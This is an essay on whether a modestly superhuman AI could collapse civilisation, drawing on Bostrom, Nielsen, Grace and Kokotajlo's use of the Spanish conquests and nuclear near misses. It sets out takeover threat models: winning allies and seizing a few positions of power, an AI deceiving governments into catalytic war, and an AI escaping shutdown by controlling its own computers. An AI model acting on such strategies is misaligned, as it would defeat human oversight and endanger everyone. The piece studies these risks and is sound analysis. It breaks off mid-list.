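# Could a mind ten times more capable than humans bring down civilisation?

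## What the claim says and what it assumes

One claim in the debate over artificial intelligence (AI) is that a mind only modestly more intelligent than humans, with motives no human has, could collapse civilisation, causing the institutions, trade and infrastructure that most people depend on to fail for good. The claim is as much about the world as about machines, because it assumes that reality has enough weaknesses for such a mind to exploit. On this view, humans have not collapsed civilisation themselves because no one has had both the ability and the desire to do it.

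The claim depends on how exploitable the world is, meaning how large an effect an agent can get from small resources by understanding how the world works. Knowledge can replace armies, factories and money in a highly exploitable world, but if exploitability is low, even a brilliant agent still needs all of those, and gathering them takes time and draws attention.

### Four premises

The claim rests on four premises, and the conclusion needs every one of them:

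- Exploitability: ways to collapse civilisation exist that do not call for the resources of a great power.
- Reach: a mind modestly above human level could find one of these ways and carry it out.
- Motive: such a mind might want to, or might not mind if collapse followed from something else it wanted.
- Weak defence: nobody would stop it in time.

If exploitability fails, even the cleverest and most hostile mind has no special weakness to exploit and has to fight civilisation by ordinary means. If such weaknesses exist but finding them takes an intellect far beyond ours, or ten years of laboratory work by a large staff, then reach fails, and a mind modestly above ours is no better placed than a well-funded human group. Without a motive, a mind that could bring down civilisation would not try. And an agent with a workable plan and the will to follow it still fails if a government, a company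 or another AI system notices early and shuts it down.

Someone who gives each of the four premises a 70 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the conclusion only a 24 per cent chance. At 90 per cent each, the figure is 66 per cent. Small disagreements about the premises therefore produce large disagreements about the danger. This calculation can also make the danger look too small, because exploitability requires only one weakness and weak defence only one gap. A critic who has refuted ten particular scenarios has not refuted the premise behind them.

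### What “ten times more capable” could mean

"An order of magnitude above humans" is a figure of speech. Calling one thing ten times another requires a scale with a true zero and equal units, such as length. Intelligence tests have neither. Test makers set the average score at 100 and space the other scores according to how people rank, so an IQ of 150 shows that a person is rare, but not how many times cleverer than average they are. An IQ of 1,000 would be 60 standard deviations above the average, while hardly anyone in the population would be expected to score more than six above it.

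In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways in which a mind could exceed ours, which the reading guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. *Quality superintelligence*, by Pablo and Leo on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines the third kind as a mind that is at least as fast as a typical human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent. It can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot, much as humans can do work that other animals cannot.

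Multiplying by ten gives a different result in each case. The guide uses the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person working ten times as fast would find it in a tenth of the time. Ten people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one, because the task does not split into parts. There is no obvious way to multiply quality by any number.

Taken literally, a factor of ten is not much. A mind running at ten times human speed would do a decade of thinking in a year, but cells would grow and parcels would arrive no faster than they do now. Ten copies of a capable person would make a small team, and humanity already has many of those. The claim is alarming only if the mind's thinking is also better, or if the multiples of speed and number are far larger. Such multiples may be easy to reach once the first mind exists. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), an essay on artificial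 superintelligence, Michael Nielsen expects that whoever can build one such mind can run a million of them, each a thousand times faster.

It also matters whether the mind is being compared with one person or with a whole society. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, objects that human power comes mostly from society and only slightly from individual brains. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average person today can order drinks from across the oceans because of other people's accumulated knowledge and systems that coordinate strangers. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took a hundred thousand people several years, and the arrival of the mathematician John von Neumann did not drastically shorten it. Grace estimates that anyone who expects an entity somewhat smarter than one person to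 outdo such a project is off by a factor of about a hundred thousand.

Grace adds that AI systems would probably be better than people at drawing on humanity's stock of knowledge and at coordinating with each other, which partly weakens the objection. The objection still applies most strongly to schemes that need an invention on the scale of the atomic bomb, and less to schemes that only need someone to see how existing inventions could be combined. How much a modestly superhuman mind could do therefore depends heavily on which weaknesses the world has.

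### Collapse, extinction and loss of control

Civilisational collapse means a lasting loss of the institutions, trade and infrastructure that keep most people alive, but with some survivors. Extinction means the death of every human being, which would be much harder to bring about. A takeover means that AI systems gain control over what happens in the world, whether or not people die.

Writers set different thresholds. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) defines devastation as any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. Bostrom set the threshold low enough to include disasters that fall short of extinction but would still justify drastic countermeasures. Civilisation could recover from such an event, so devastation in his sense is milder than collapse. Nielsen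 treats the outcomes as a spectrum, since a catastrophe that kills hundreds of millions could set off wars and breakdowns that kill everyone else.

Even people who expect an AI takeover do not all expect it to kill everyone. In the discussion under Nate Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?*, one commenter guessed that a takeover by AI systems with the wrong goals had a 50 per cent chance of killing more than 99 per cent of people, and that in two thirds of those cases nobody would survive. The commenter later lowered the 50 per cent estimate to 20 per cent, and put the chance of more than half of humanity dying at 40 per cent. These are personal guesses with no data behind them, but they show that even one person can consider very different outcomes possible.

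Collapse is the easiest of the three to bring about. Extinction requires killing everyone, including people on remote islands and people who know that something is coming. A takeover requires the AI systems to keep power stations and chip factories running and fend off rivals for as long as they intend to stay in charge. To cause collapse, an agent only has to do enough damage that hunger, disease and war continue the destruction without its involvement.

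Collapse is the easiest outcome to cause, but an AI with long-range plans has good reason to keep civilisation going, at least until it can manage alone, because it runs on electricity and hardware that a working civilisation supplies. Collapse would suit an AI that places no value on its own survival, or one whose goals expire soon. It could also come from an AI that failed to foresee it. The claim therefore needs a stronger assumption about motive than talk of hostile superintelligence might suggest.

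### Motives unlike ours

Nonhuman motives are goals that lack the human concern for one's own life, kin, status and fellow humans. The argument that a very capable mind could have such goals starts from the observation that skill at reaching goals does not determine which goals a mind has. A chess program can get stronger for decades and still aim only at checkmate. The general version, which philosophers call the orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence can go together with more or less any final goal. The thesis is only about what is possible, so how often a given way of training AI systems produces strange goals is an empirical question.

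An agent of this kind could do harm without hating anyone. The Singularity Institute's *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010) makes this point under the heading “Indifference, Not Malice”. Soares describes two ways in which an indifferent AI could kill. First, it could kill as a side effect of gathering energy. Living things contain usable energy, and an agent that wants energy has reason to take it whenever collecting it yields more than it uses, even if the sun offers far more. Second, it could kill to remove an obstacle. People who have built one superintelligence can build another, which might become a rival to the first, and getting rid of them could be simpler than watching them forever.

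In a reply to Soares's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano puts the chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths at about one half, but he finds the argument that an AI would kill people to gain resources weak. By his estimate, killing humans would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources, and keeping the Earth livable would delay its plans by perhaps a month, so even a slight preference for human survival would be enough for it to spare people. He thinks conflict is a more likely cause of death. AI systems at war with one another may take whatever helps them win, and a weak AI may carry out threats, or kill people because it has no other way to make itself safe from them. If Christiano is right, a mind only modestly above human level is in some respects more dangerous than a vastly superior one, which could leave people alone with little risk to itself.

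Grace doubts that the goals would be so alien. An AI that learns values from human examples may end up with values close to human ones, just as image generators learn to draw faces with noses without being told about them. She also points out that many goals are short-term. Someone who mainly wants to win the timed chess game they are playing has no use for a plan to accumulate resources.

These doubts matter less if a human supplies the motive. Nielsen thinks arguments about rogue machines have led many people to dismiss the danger for the wrong reason, because a person who wants the world to end could ask a capable system for help. Developers train their systems to refuse such requests, but he considers those refusals unstable, since others can build a system without them or retrain one to drop them. In his view the problem is the capability itself, and a machine's own motives are only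 one of several reasons it might be used to cause harm.

### Where the idea comes from

The idea has no single author. One early form is a joke that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. *Is Moore’s Law for Mad Science Inevitable?* attributes the joke to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. It is modelled on Moore's law, the forecast by Intel's co-founder Gordon Moore that the number of transistors on a chip would keep doubling.

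Taken literally, the joke describes a rapid change. If the threshold were an IQ of 160, roughly 250,000 people in a world of eight billion would meet it. Twenty-two and a half years later, the threshold would be 145, and about 11 million people would meet it. The number grows so fast because scores closer to the average are more common.

Nobody has measured such a threshold, and destroying civilisation takes more than intelligence. A person may understand exactly how a weapon works but be unable to get the material for it. *open problems in the law of mad science*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats the joke as a serious view of the world but calls it vague. The writer restates it as a drop of *x* points every *y* years, then asks whether *x* and *y* stay constant through history and what they depend on. The writer guesses that they depend mostly on economic growth, which would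 put the relief of poverty in tension with safety.

In Yudkowsky's joke, the intelligence needed to destroy the world falls towards that of ordinary people, whereas in the claim about superhuman AI, a mind rises towards the level needed. Grace, laying out the argument she meant to criticise, distinguished two reasons superhuman AI might destroy humanity quickly. It might reach exceptional heights of intelligence, or highly destructive ideas might lie within reach of minds only mildly beyond our own. Defenders of the first route must show that AI will become exceptionally intelligent. The second route needs only a small advance beyond human intelligence, but its defenders must show that such ideas exist just above the level at which humans have been searching. The claim under examination takes the second route.

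Nielsen reaches the same conclusion by considering science and technology. His underlying concern is whether the universe allows dangerous capabilities that are likely to be discovered. In his view, a superintelligence would matter because it might quickly discover things that would otherwise take centuries to find, or never be found at all.

### Vulnerable and friendly worlds

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, and Bostrom credits luck for this more than care or wisdom. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point yield capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently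 leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition has three parts:

- Limited preventive policing. States cannot watch and intervene reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for a person or small group to do something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
- Limited global governance. The world has no dependable way of solving coordination problems between states, least of all where vital security interests are at stake.
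- Diverse motives. Many actors pursue money, power, status or comfort, and a few would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the apocalyptic residual.

Weak defence here means limited policing and governance, and the apocalyptic residual is the group with a motive to cause destruction. Bostrom then argues from the number of people able to cause it. If *N* people have the means, and each independently has a chance *p* of using it, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If *p* is one in a million, this chance is 0.1 per cent with a thousand such people and 63 per cent with a million. How many attempts civilisation can survive depends on how much harm each one does. A technology can therefore be a black ball if it makes extreme harm moderately easy or moderate harm extremely easy, as in his thought experiment of atomic bombs that anyone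 could make from household materials.

This reasoning applies only partly to AI. A million copies of one system probably share whatever goals their training gave them, so their goals are closer to a single draw than to a million independent ones. The number of copies adds little danger if those goals are benign, but if they are not, all of the copies may be willing to cause harm.

The danger is what Nielsen (2023) calls a recipe for ruin, a simple, easily executed way of causing immense destruction that is close to ungovernable. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* shows how such a recipe could exist unsuspected by imagining a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands made of magnesium grains thinly coated in oxide. Carbon dioxide smothers ordinary fires, so the inhabitants have never seen one. But burning magnesium is hot enough to break down carbon dioxide, and the oxygen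 released keeps the fire going. The first inhabitants to learn enough chemistry could light a fire that swept across the sands, though before then the idea would have sounded absurd.

The example is also a reply to the common reassurance that anything so easy would have happened by accident long ago. Nielsen notes that there are so many ways to arrange matter that billions of years of chance have produced almost none of them. An agent with the relevant understanding would not search at random, but where disasters are likely to be found. A long history without such disasters is therefore good evidence against those that need only bad luck, but much weaker evidence against those that need insight. Physics alone cannot settle the issue either, because much depends on accidents of history. For instance, whether a germ can cause a pandemic depends partly on the immune systems of those exposed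 to it.

Nielsen proposes a rough converse of Bostrom's hypothesis, the friendly world hypothesis: it is extremely unlikely that anyone will attain capabilities that make the end of civilisation near-inevitable, even if the semi-anarchic default condition persists. He did not frame it as a strict denial, and he sees a range of positions between the two. Nielsen writes that he implicitly believed in a friendly world for most of his life but has come to doubt it. Bostrom leaves open whether his own hypothesis is true, but he thinks it unreasonable, given the available evidence, to be confident that it is false. Neither gives a recipe, and Nielsen says that none is yet known.

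### Why civilisation has survived so far

Supporters of the claim must explain why civilisation still stands in a world full of weaknesses. They argue that the people able to bring it down have not wanted to, because they wished to go on living, had families and reputations, and cared what became of their countries, while those who did want to have lacked the ability. Nielsen observes that the wish to end the world is more common than one might assume, but that it often comes with serious mental illness, and that the groups who share it, the best known being the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, are mostly not very competent.

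Few people have both the ability and the wish to destroy, and this may not be a coincidence. A person acquires dangerous skills through years of schooling and work among colleagues, and somebody who hates the world tends to drop out along the way or lose the trust of others. If Grace is right that human power comes mostly through society, society also has many chances to withhold it. An AI system would acquire its skills in training, without going through this long selection process. Supporters and critics of the claim disagree about whether training on human writing passes on human concerns along with human knowledge.

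If we have survived because the people able to destroy civilisation have not wanted to, we would expect people to hold the most destructive means for decades without using them. Close calls would come from fear, rivalry and error, and seldom from a desire for destruction. Scientists who foresee a catastrophe from their own research would tend to step back from that work. We would not expect any of this restraint to carry over to an agent without the human stake in the outcome.

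If limited ability explains why no one has brought down civilisation, people who try should fail for reasons that more skill would fix, such as botched production, poor planning or careless secrecy. The more skilled among them should also do more harm. Under the friendly world hypothesis, however, even a group with money, trained scientists and years of undisturbed work would fail to produce anything that could bring civilisation down.

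## The Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru: small forces that brought down empires

In the early sixteenth century, two Spanish expeditions of a few hundred men each attacked the largest empires in the Americas, and both empires fell within a few years. Humans have therefore brought down civilisations, though not their own. The conquests mainly show how far a small force's power can reach and how poorly a large empire can defend itself. The attackers had ordinary human minds and few resources, yet defenders with large armies and far better knowledge of the country failed to stop them in time.

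### Mexico

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. Inland, the Mexica people ruled the Aztec empire from Tenochtitlan, an island city of a quarter of a million. In *Burying the White Gods* (2003), the historian Camilla Townsend notes that Cortés was legally a traitor, because he had sailed from Cuba without the governor's permission. He learned through translators that the empire made other city-states pay tribute or fight, and saw that his best strategy was to turn those city-states against it.

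Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Mexica, fought the Spaniards briefly and then became their most important ally. Townsend attributes this to force as much as to shared hatred. Cortés burned more than ten Tlaxcalan villages and guarded his camp so closely that Tlaxcala could not retaliate. Its leaders could not protect their families from him, and they could not risk having a second powerful enemy.

In November 1519, the Spaniards entered Tenochtitlan and met the emperor, Moctezuma. Cortés later claimed to have won Moctezuma's allegiance to the Spanish king, arrested him a week later and ruled through him for more than five months. Townsend finds this hard to believe. The Spaniards depended on the city for all their food, and Cortés did not try in those months to send anyone news of his triumph. He also had a legal reason to invent a surrender, since the king could annex only lands that submitted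 freely or were conquered in a just war. Townsend thinks the arrest came in April 1520, when a larger Spanish force landed to seize Cortés and he had nothing left to lose. Others share her doubts. In Publishers Weekly's *Questioning the Conquest* (2017), the historian Matthew Restall says many of the facts he examined about the meeting were invented or propagated 500 years ago.

Cortés marched to the coast, defeated the new arrivals and recruited hundreds of them. Meanwhile, the men he had left in Tenochtitlan massacred people at a religious festival, and the city rose against them. When the Spaniards fled along the causeways on the night of 30 June 1520, they lost between 400 and 600 men, along with at least a thousand Tlaxcalans.

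The survivors recovered in Tlaxcala while smallpox spread through central Mexico. In May 1521, Cortés returned with roughly 900 to 1,300 Spanish infantry, 86 horsemen, 13 small warships for the lake, and an allied army estimated at 50,000 to 200,000. On these figures, Spaniards made up less than 3 per cent of his force. The Mexica had perhaps 80,000 warriors, and five weeks into the siege they won a battle and captured at least 40 Spaniards, but the city fell on 13 August.

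### Peru

Francisco Pizarro had even fewer men, and his success depended more on one act of treachery. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who stresses that he is not a historian, puts Pizarro's force at 168 soldiers. They arrived in 1532, during an epidemic and a civil war over the Inca throne. Pizarro promised peace, so Atahualpa, who had just defeated his brother, agreed to meet him. The Spaniards ambushed Atahualpa's retinue and took him hostage. His soldiers nearby drew back, probably out of confusion and fear for his life.

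Pizarro gave orders through his captive for months, then killed him, allied with some of the Inca generals and took the capital, Cuzco. The Spaniards continued to govern through puppet rulers. One of them, Manco Inca, escaped and led a rebellion that destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements but failed to retake Cuzco. The Spaniards then fought a civil war among themselves, and Kokotajlo dates their complete control of the region to 1572, forty years after Pizarro's arrival.

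### The conquests as a precedent for AI

Kokotajlo argues that an AI starting out in a laboratory, with little money and no army, might need only a moderate advantage over its opponents, not godlike powers, to overcome the rest of the world. He points to the conquistadors, who defeated empires some ten thousand times their size with what he considers a moderate advantage. Their early guns took two minutes to reload, they knew little about the places they invaded, and they fought one another along the way.

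Kokotajlo doubts that equipment alone explains the result. He thinks that if Cortés had given all his weapons to 500 local warriors, trained them and gone home, they would not have conquered Mexico, even though they knew it far better than Cortés did. He concludes that the Spaniards were also better at strategy and diplomacy, which he attributes to experience, because Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands and Pizarro could learn from Cortés. But 500 Tlaxcalans with horses, steel and cannon would have had Tlaxcala's whole army behind them from the first day, and it is not obvious that they would have failed.

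In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo describes conquest as a diplomatic process. A conqueror persuades people to obey by looking like the claimant everyone else will end up obeying, and by beating rivals one at a time. Each victory brings allies for the next battle. One commenter compared this growth to an epidemic and said that, above some threshold, a conqueror's gains depend more on the number of people available to conquer than on the size of the original advantage, so a small lead could have an enormous effect.

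Others have since used Cortés and Pizarro in much the same way, arguing that a small force need only seize a few positions of power, after which the society's own chain of command carries out the invader's orders. Peru fits this argument better than Mexico. Holding Atahualpa captive gave Pizarro control over people he could never have beaten in battle. If Townsend is right, Cortés had no such control for most of his stay in Tenochtitlan, and when he did seize the emperor, the city soon drove him out.

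*Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors* bases its comparison on similarities in how human and artificial power-seekers behave. But it lists assumptions that might not hold, including that several AIs compete and that some expect to lose ground to others. An AI that expected to lose ground would have a reason to act before its success was assured. Cortés gambled in similar circumstances, when his own government was trying to arrest him.

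### Disease

According to ICT, a news outlet covering Indigenous affairs, Restall attributes the Aztec defeat to contagious disease, political rivalries in the Valley of Mexico and Spanish steel. The most common objection to Kokotajlo's argument concerns disease. If disease decided the war, we can learn little from the conquests about what a clever minority can do.

The objection is stronger for Peru. In the account that the biologist Jared Diamond popularised in *Guns, Germs, and Steel*, smallpox spread overland from Spanish settlements and killed the Inca emperor and his heir in about 1526. Pizarro arrived during the war of succession that followed. In Mexico, by contrast, Kokotajlo points out that smallpox arrived only after Cortés had reached the capital and lost it, that it killed his allies as well as his enemies, and that a huge army still defended the city to the end. Townsend likewise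 argues that disease weakened both sides and did not determine the outcome.

Some argue that even an epidemic that cut an empire's strength by nine tenths would not fully explain its defeat, because invaders who had faced odds of ten thousand to one would still face a thousand to one. Critics answer that a country that loses most of its people, along with its ruler and his heir, keeps much less than a tenth of its strength, because nobody knows whom to obey.

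Kokotajlo's third example, Afonso de Albuquerque, was meant to avoid the problem, since neither plague nor civil war helped him. Between 1506 and 1513, Albuquerque seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand European soldiers, though some of his enemies had more cannon than he did. But he did not try to overthrow the empires behind the ports, and he had more support from home than Cortés or Pizarro. His career is better evidence that a small force can seize valuable positions than that it can bring down a civilisation. Kokotajlo at one point limited his conclusion to times of chaos and disruption, then withdrew the limit after reading three history books.

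### Who was using whom

The odds of ten thousand to one are misleading because the Spaniards did not fight alone. According to Publishers Weekly's review of *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, Restall argues that Indigenous allies vastly outnumbered the conquistadors and that the conquest was in many respects a civil war among Indigenous peoples. In *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, a survey of recent books, Dyck (2024) reports that thousands of Cañari warriors accompanied the Spanish captain Sebastián de Belalcázar in the north of the Inca empire.

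Kokotajlo can accept all this, since winning allies is central to his model, but he disagrees with the historians about who deserves the credit. He thinks the Spaniards skilfully divided their enemies, while Restall thinks local rulers used the Spaniards in their own wars. On the road to Tenochtitlan, for example, the expedition made a puzzling detour to Cholula and massacred its lords. Cortés told the king that he was preventing an ambush. According to the history site Not Even Past, Restall argues that the Tlaxcalans planned the massacre to punish Cholula for deserting their alliance and joining the Aztecs. HistoryNet quotes him calling Cortés “a mediocre captain” who was extremely lucky.

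If Restall is right, the fall of Tenochtitlan is poor evidence of how much a small force can achieve by its own planning, because the plan that succeeded was largely Tlaxcala's. It is still good evidence that a society can be poorly defended against newcomers. In Restall's account, as Kirkus Reviews summarises it, Moctezuma was a shrewd strategist who thought he could use the Spanish to strengthen his own rule. Tlaxcala hoped to use them against Moctezuma. Both had sensible reasons, and between them they gave a few hundred strangers food, information and an army. A newcomer does not have to outwit a divided society if each faction has its own reasons to help.

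Such help can also end. Commenters on Kokotajlo's talk observed that Indigenous states tended to seek allies against the strongest power in the area, so they should eventually have united against the Spaniards. Some did turn on them. In Guatemala, the Kaqchikel joined the conquistador Pedro de Alvarado against their neighbours and later rose against Spanish rule twice. These revolts came too late to expel the Spaniards.

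### Slow conquests and failed ones

Restall also attacks what he calls the myth of completion, the belief that the Spaniards completed the conquest within a few years. Dyck describes a generation of historians whose accounts continue long after the capitals fell. In Peru, an Inca state held out at Vilcabamba, and Inca forces captured Spanish horses and made prisoners produce gunpowder. Times Higher Education's *Heroics of social climbing cowboys* (2004) complained that Restall sometimes attacked straw men, because earlier revisionists had already dissected many of his myths. This criticism of his originality does not weaken the evidence of long resistance.

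The defenders were able to learn, but they started only after losing their rulers and capitals. When a defence is weak, how early people recognise a threat matters more than how cleverly they eventually respond.

Looking only at Cortés and Pizarro also exaggerates the chances of success. Kokotajlo says there were few failed attempts, but in his talk he estimates that perhaps six to twelve Spanish parties wandered the Americas, found little and starved. He adds that Cortés and Pizarro nearly ended the same way. Alvarado's 1534 expedition to Ecuador failed badly even though his men had the same weapons and immunities as Pizarro's. Many of them froze in the Andes, and the survivors found that a rival had already founded a city at Quito.

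### How much of the advantage was intelligence

None of these historians thinks the Spaniards won because they were more intelligent. Townsend rejects the story that the Mexica mistook Cortés for a returning god, a story that first took shape decades after the conquest. She argues that the Mexica quickly grasped the difference in technology and responded sensibly. That difference arose because Eurasia had protein-rich crops much earlier, so its people settled down to farm earlier and had thousands of extra years to develop metalworking, ships and guns.

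Townsend considers these advantages large enough to make conquest inevitable, by Cortés or by somebody after him. Metal armour stopped most arrows, three horses could turn a desperate fight into a rout, and ships brought reinforcements from places the Mexica could not attack. Several of the newer histories Dyck reviews give technology less weight and alliances more. On either account, the conquests show how much an existing lead can achieve, but not whether intelligence could produce such a lead from nothing. Kokotajlo replies that if the Spaniards had no advantage in cunning, an AI would need even less than he supposed. That follows only if the AI has some substitute for the Spaniards' steel, horses and immunity.

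An AI would not start with better weapons than its opponents, since it would be running on machines that they built. Kokotajlo suggests that better software might be enough, such as software for piloting drones, breaking into computers or spreading propaganda. An AI would have no practice at conquest, but its opponents would never have fought an AI, and it would know far more about them than Cortés knew about Mexico. It could not catch a human disease, but it would have to find or make one to use against people, whereas the Spaniards spread theirs without trying.

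An AI's supply lines would be more exposed than the Spaniards' were. The Mexica had no way to strike at Spain, whereas a government can cut the power to a data centre if it knows which one to target. Extra copies of the AI could serve as reinforcements, but only on computers it controlled. The Spanish advantage most likely to carry over to an AI is that they arrived among rival powers willing to deal with a dangerous stranger.

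### What the conquerors wanted

Cortés's expedition was officially meant to explore and to spread Christianity, but *Conquistadors and Aztecs* (Macquire, 2023) says everyone involved knew it was mainly about gold and slaves. The conquerors were also deliberately cruel. *Conquest* (Winter) cites the priest Bartolomé de Las Casas, who in 1542 accused them of wholesale slaughter and of enjoying the violence.

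The Spaniards needed the population alive to grow food, pay tribute and work in the mines, so they left many local rulers in place and took over existing systems of tribute and forced labour. Epidemics killed far more people than the conquerors had any reason to kill. Some estimates put the eventual loss from Old World diseases at 90 per cent or more of the population of the Americas. The Spaniards did not plan these epidemics or understand how they spread, but they stayed despite the deaths.

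Much of the destruction was therefore a side effect that the conquerors were willing to accept. It was incomplete partly because they depended on labour. The Aztec and Inca states fell, but many communities survived. Nahuatl records from the 1550s describe towns in central Mexico still pursuing local interests in largely familiar ways. An agent with no use for human labour would lack that reason for restraint.

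## Nuclear weapons: the means of destruction in the hands of people who want to live

Nuclear weapons gave a few leaders the means to bring down their own civilisation, whereas Cortés and Pizarro had destroyed other people's states without endangering their own. According to *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026), the great powers became able to threaten humanity's existence in about 1960. Their arsenals peaked at around 70,000 warheads in 1986, and Nielsen writes that enough remain to destroy every city of more than 100,000 people.

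Nuclear weapons are the best test of the idea that human motives have protected civilisation, because the people who control them can clearly do great harm. Nobody has exploded one in war since August 1945, which fits the idea, but fear of retaliation or luck could also explain it.

### Deterrence

Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening retaliation that the attacker would see as outweighing any gain. It works only if the attacker expects retaliation and values something it can destroy.

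The superpowers could not always count on being able to retaliate. If each side can destroy the other's weapons on the ground, both have reason to strike first in a crisis, and Bostrom notes that American war plans leaned much more towards a first strike before the mid-1960s. Many strategists think the danger eased once both superpowers had a secure second strike, meaning enough weapons to retaliate even after the worst attack the enemy could make. Missile submarines helped most, because an attacker had little hope of finding them all at once. The United States also kept bombers in the air around the clock for a time, but this was expensive and raised the risk of an accidental or unauthorised attack.

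This stability depended on technical facts that could have been different. The wish to live normally keeps both sides from starting a war. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, that same wish might have led each side to fire first out of fear, though neither wanted a war.

Concern for other people explains less of the record. The only country to use atomic bombs dropped them on an enemy that had none. Bostrom recounts that many scientists had justified their work on the bomb by fear that Nazi Germany would build one first, but they carried on after Germany's defeat. One of them, Leo Szilard, argued in vain for demonstrating the bomb over an unpopulated area. Yet the United States did not attack the Soviet Union during the four years after the war when no other country had the bomb, and fear of nuclear retaliation cannot have been the reason. It had few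 bombs at first, but revulsion at what the first two had done probably mattered as well.

### Two near misses

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American warships found the Soviet submarine B-59 and dropped small explosive charges to make it surface. The crew had lost contact with Moscow, and men were fainting from the heat and bad air. The Americans did not know that the submarine carried a nuclear torpedo. According to Vadim Orlov, a signals intelligence officer on board, Captain Valentin Savitsky thought war might already have begun and ordered his men to ready the torpedo, shouting that they would die but would not disgrace the navy. Vasili Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine's brigade, talked him out of it. Other accounts differ on how close Savitsky came to firing.

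If Orlov remembered correctly, honour and anger overrode the captain's wish to live. It helped that Arkhipov, a colleague of equal rank, stayed calm and had enough standing to be heard. A year earlier, Arkhipov had been aboard another submarine when its reactor failed and radiation killed several of the crew, so he knew better than most what such weapons might do to people.

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a bunker near Moscow that received data from early-warning satellites. The system reported one missile launch from the United States, then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm, although he later said he had been far from certain. The system was new, ground radar showed nothing, and he expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the warnings.

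Petrov could not launch anything himself, and officers above him might have doubted the alarm too, but his reasoning is instructive because he assumed that the Americans also wanted to live. Nobody who hopes to survive a nuclear war starts one with five missiles and leaves the enemy's arsenal intact, though an attacker indifferent to its own survival might do so. Petrov also said in later interviews that he did not want to be responsible for starting a third world war, which gave him a motive to look for reasons to doubt the alarm.

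Both incidents arose from fear and error, as one would expect if the people with the ability to destroy civilisation did not want to.

### What would restrain an agent without these motives

A threat to destroy cities would not deter an AI that does not care about the people in them. A threat to switch off the AI might deter it, even if it does not fear death, because it could not pursue its goals once switched off. But a government can make that threat only if it knows which computers the AI runs on and can reach every copy. The threat would also not deter an AI whose goals do not require it to keep running.

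Some restraints work whatever the attacker wants. Guards, locks and launch codes keep outsiders away from the weapons, and many procedures require two people to act together. Bostrom notes that no non-state group is believed ever to have possessed a nuclear weapon. An AI would face the same barriers and would also need people's help to get past most of them.

These barriers help less if the AI deceives the people behind them. Cold War strategists worried about catalytic war, in which a third party provokes two nuclear powers into fighting each other. An agent that could convince a government it was under attack would not need weapons, because fear of losing its chance to retaliate could drive the government to launch its own. Defence then depends on people like Petrov, who distrust an alarm and have time to think about it.

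### If bombs had been easy to make

Deterrence also depends on only a small number of actors having nuclear weapons. After Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933, bombs turned out to need material that is very difficult and expensive to produce. In his “easy nukes” thought experiment, Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, some glass and a piece of metal had been enough, so that the number of owners was no longer limited.

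In his story, Szilard tries to keep the discovery secret, but he cannot persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why. If the government closed physics departments, students would wonder why, and some would work it out. It could confiscate glass, but probably only after several cities had been lost. In the optimistic version, people abandon the cities and live under strict surveillance. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build more, and the danger returns when their descendants relearn how to make glass and generate electricity.

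How easy a weapon can be to make before it threatens civilisation depends on how much harm each attempt does. Bostrom thinks most cities might survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small bomb. If the same team could instead make a germ that killed billions, he expects civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years.

The price of energy does not explain why nuclear weapons are scarce. A kilotonne of explosive yield is a little over 4 trillion joules, or about 1.2 million kilowatt-hours. At a wholesale price of about 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, Nielsen estimates that this much electricity would cost on the order of $50,000. Some weapons have cost less per kilotonne. He cites a study that put the cost of one American thermonuclear bomb at $4.9 million in 1996, or about $8,000 per kilotonne in 2023 dollars. The Manhattan Project, by comparison, cost more than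 $20 billion.

Most of the protection therefore comes from how hard it is to obtain the special material. The weapon designer Ted Taylor spoke of a way to make a bomb that was so simple he refused to describe it, but Nielsen points out that the states that have the material still control it fairly well. Intelligence alone would not substitute for the material. A cheap way around this difficulty would remove much of the protection, and the energy required does not rule one out.

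But a low energy cost is only weak evidence that a cheap method exists. Putting a kilogram into orbit takes about 9 kilowatt-hours, which is less than 50 cents' worth of electricity at the same price. After six decades of work by very able engineers, launching a kilogram still cost more than a thousand dollars.

### Four kinds of vulnerability

“Easy nukes” is one of four ways in which Bostrom thinks technology could make civilisation vulnerable:

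- Easy nukes (Type 1): a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the few people who want mass destruction make devastation extremely likely.
- Safe first strike (Type 2a): powerful actors are able to devastate civilisation and have incentives to do it.
- Worse global warming (Type 2b): a great many actors each have an incentive to do slight damage, and the damage adds up to devastation. Bostrom imagines a climate so sensitive that the Earth warms by 15 or 20°C instead of 3°C.
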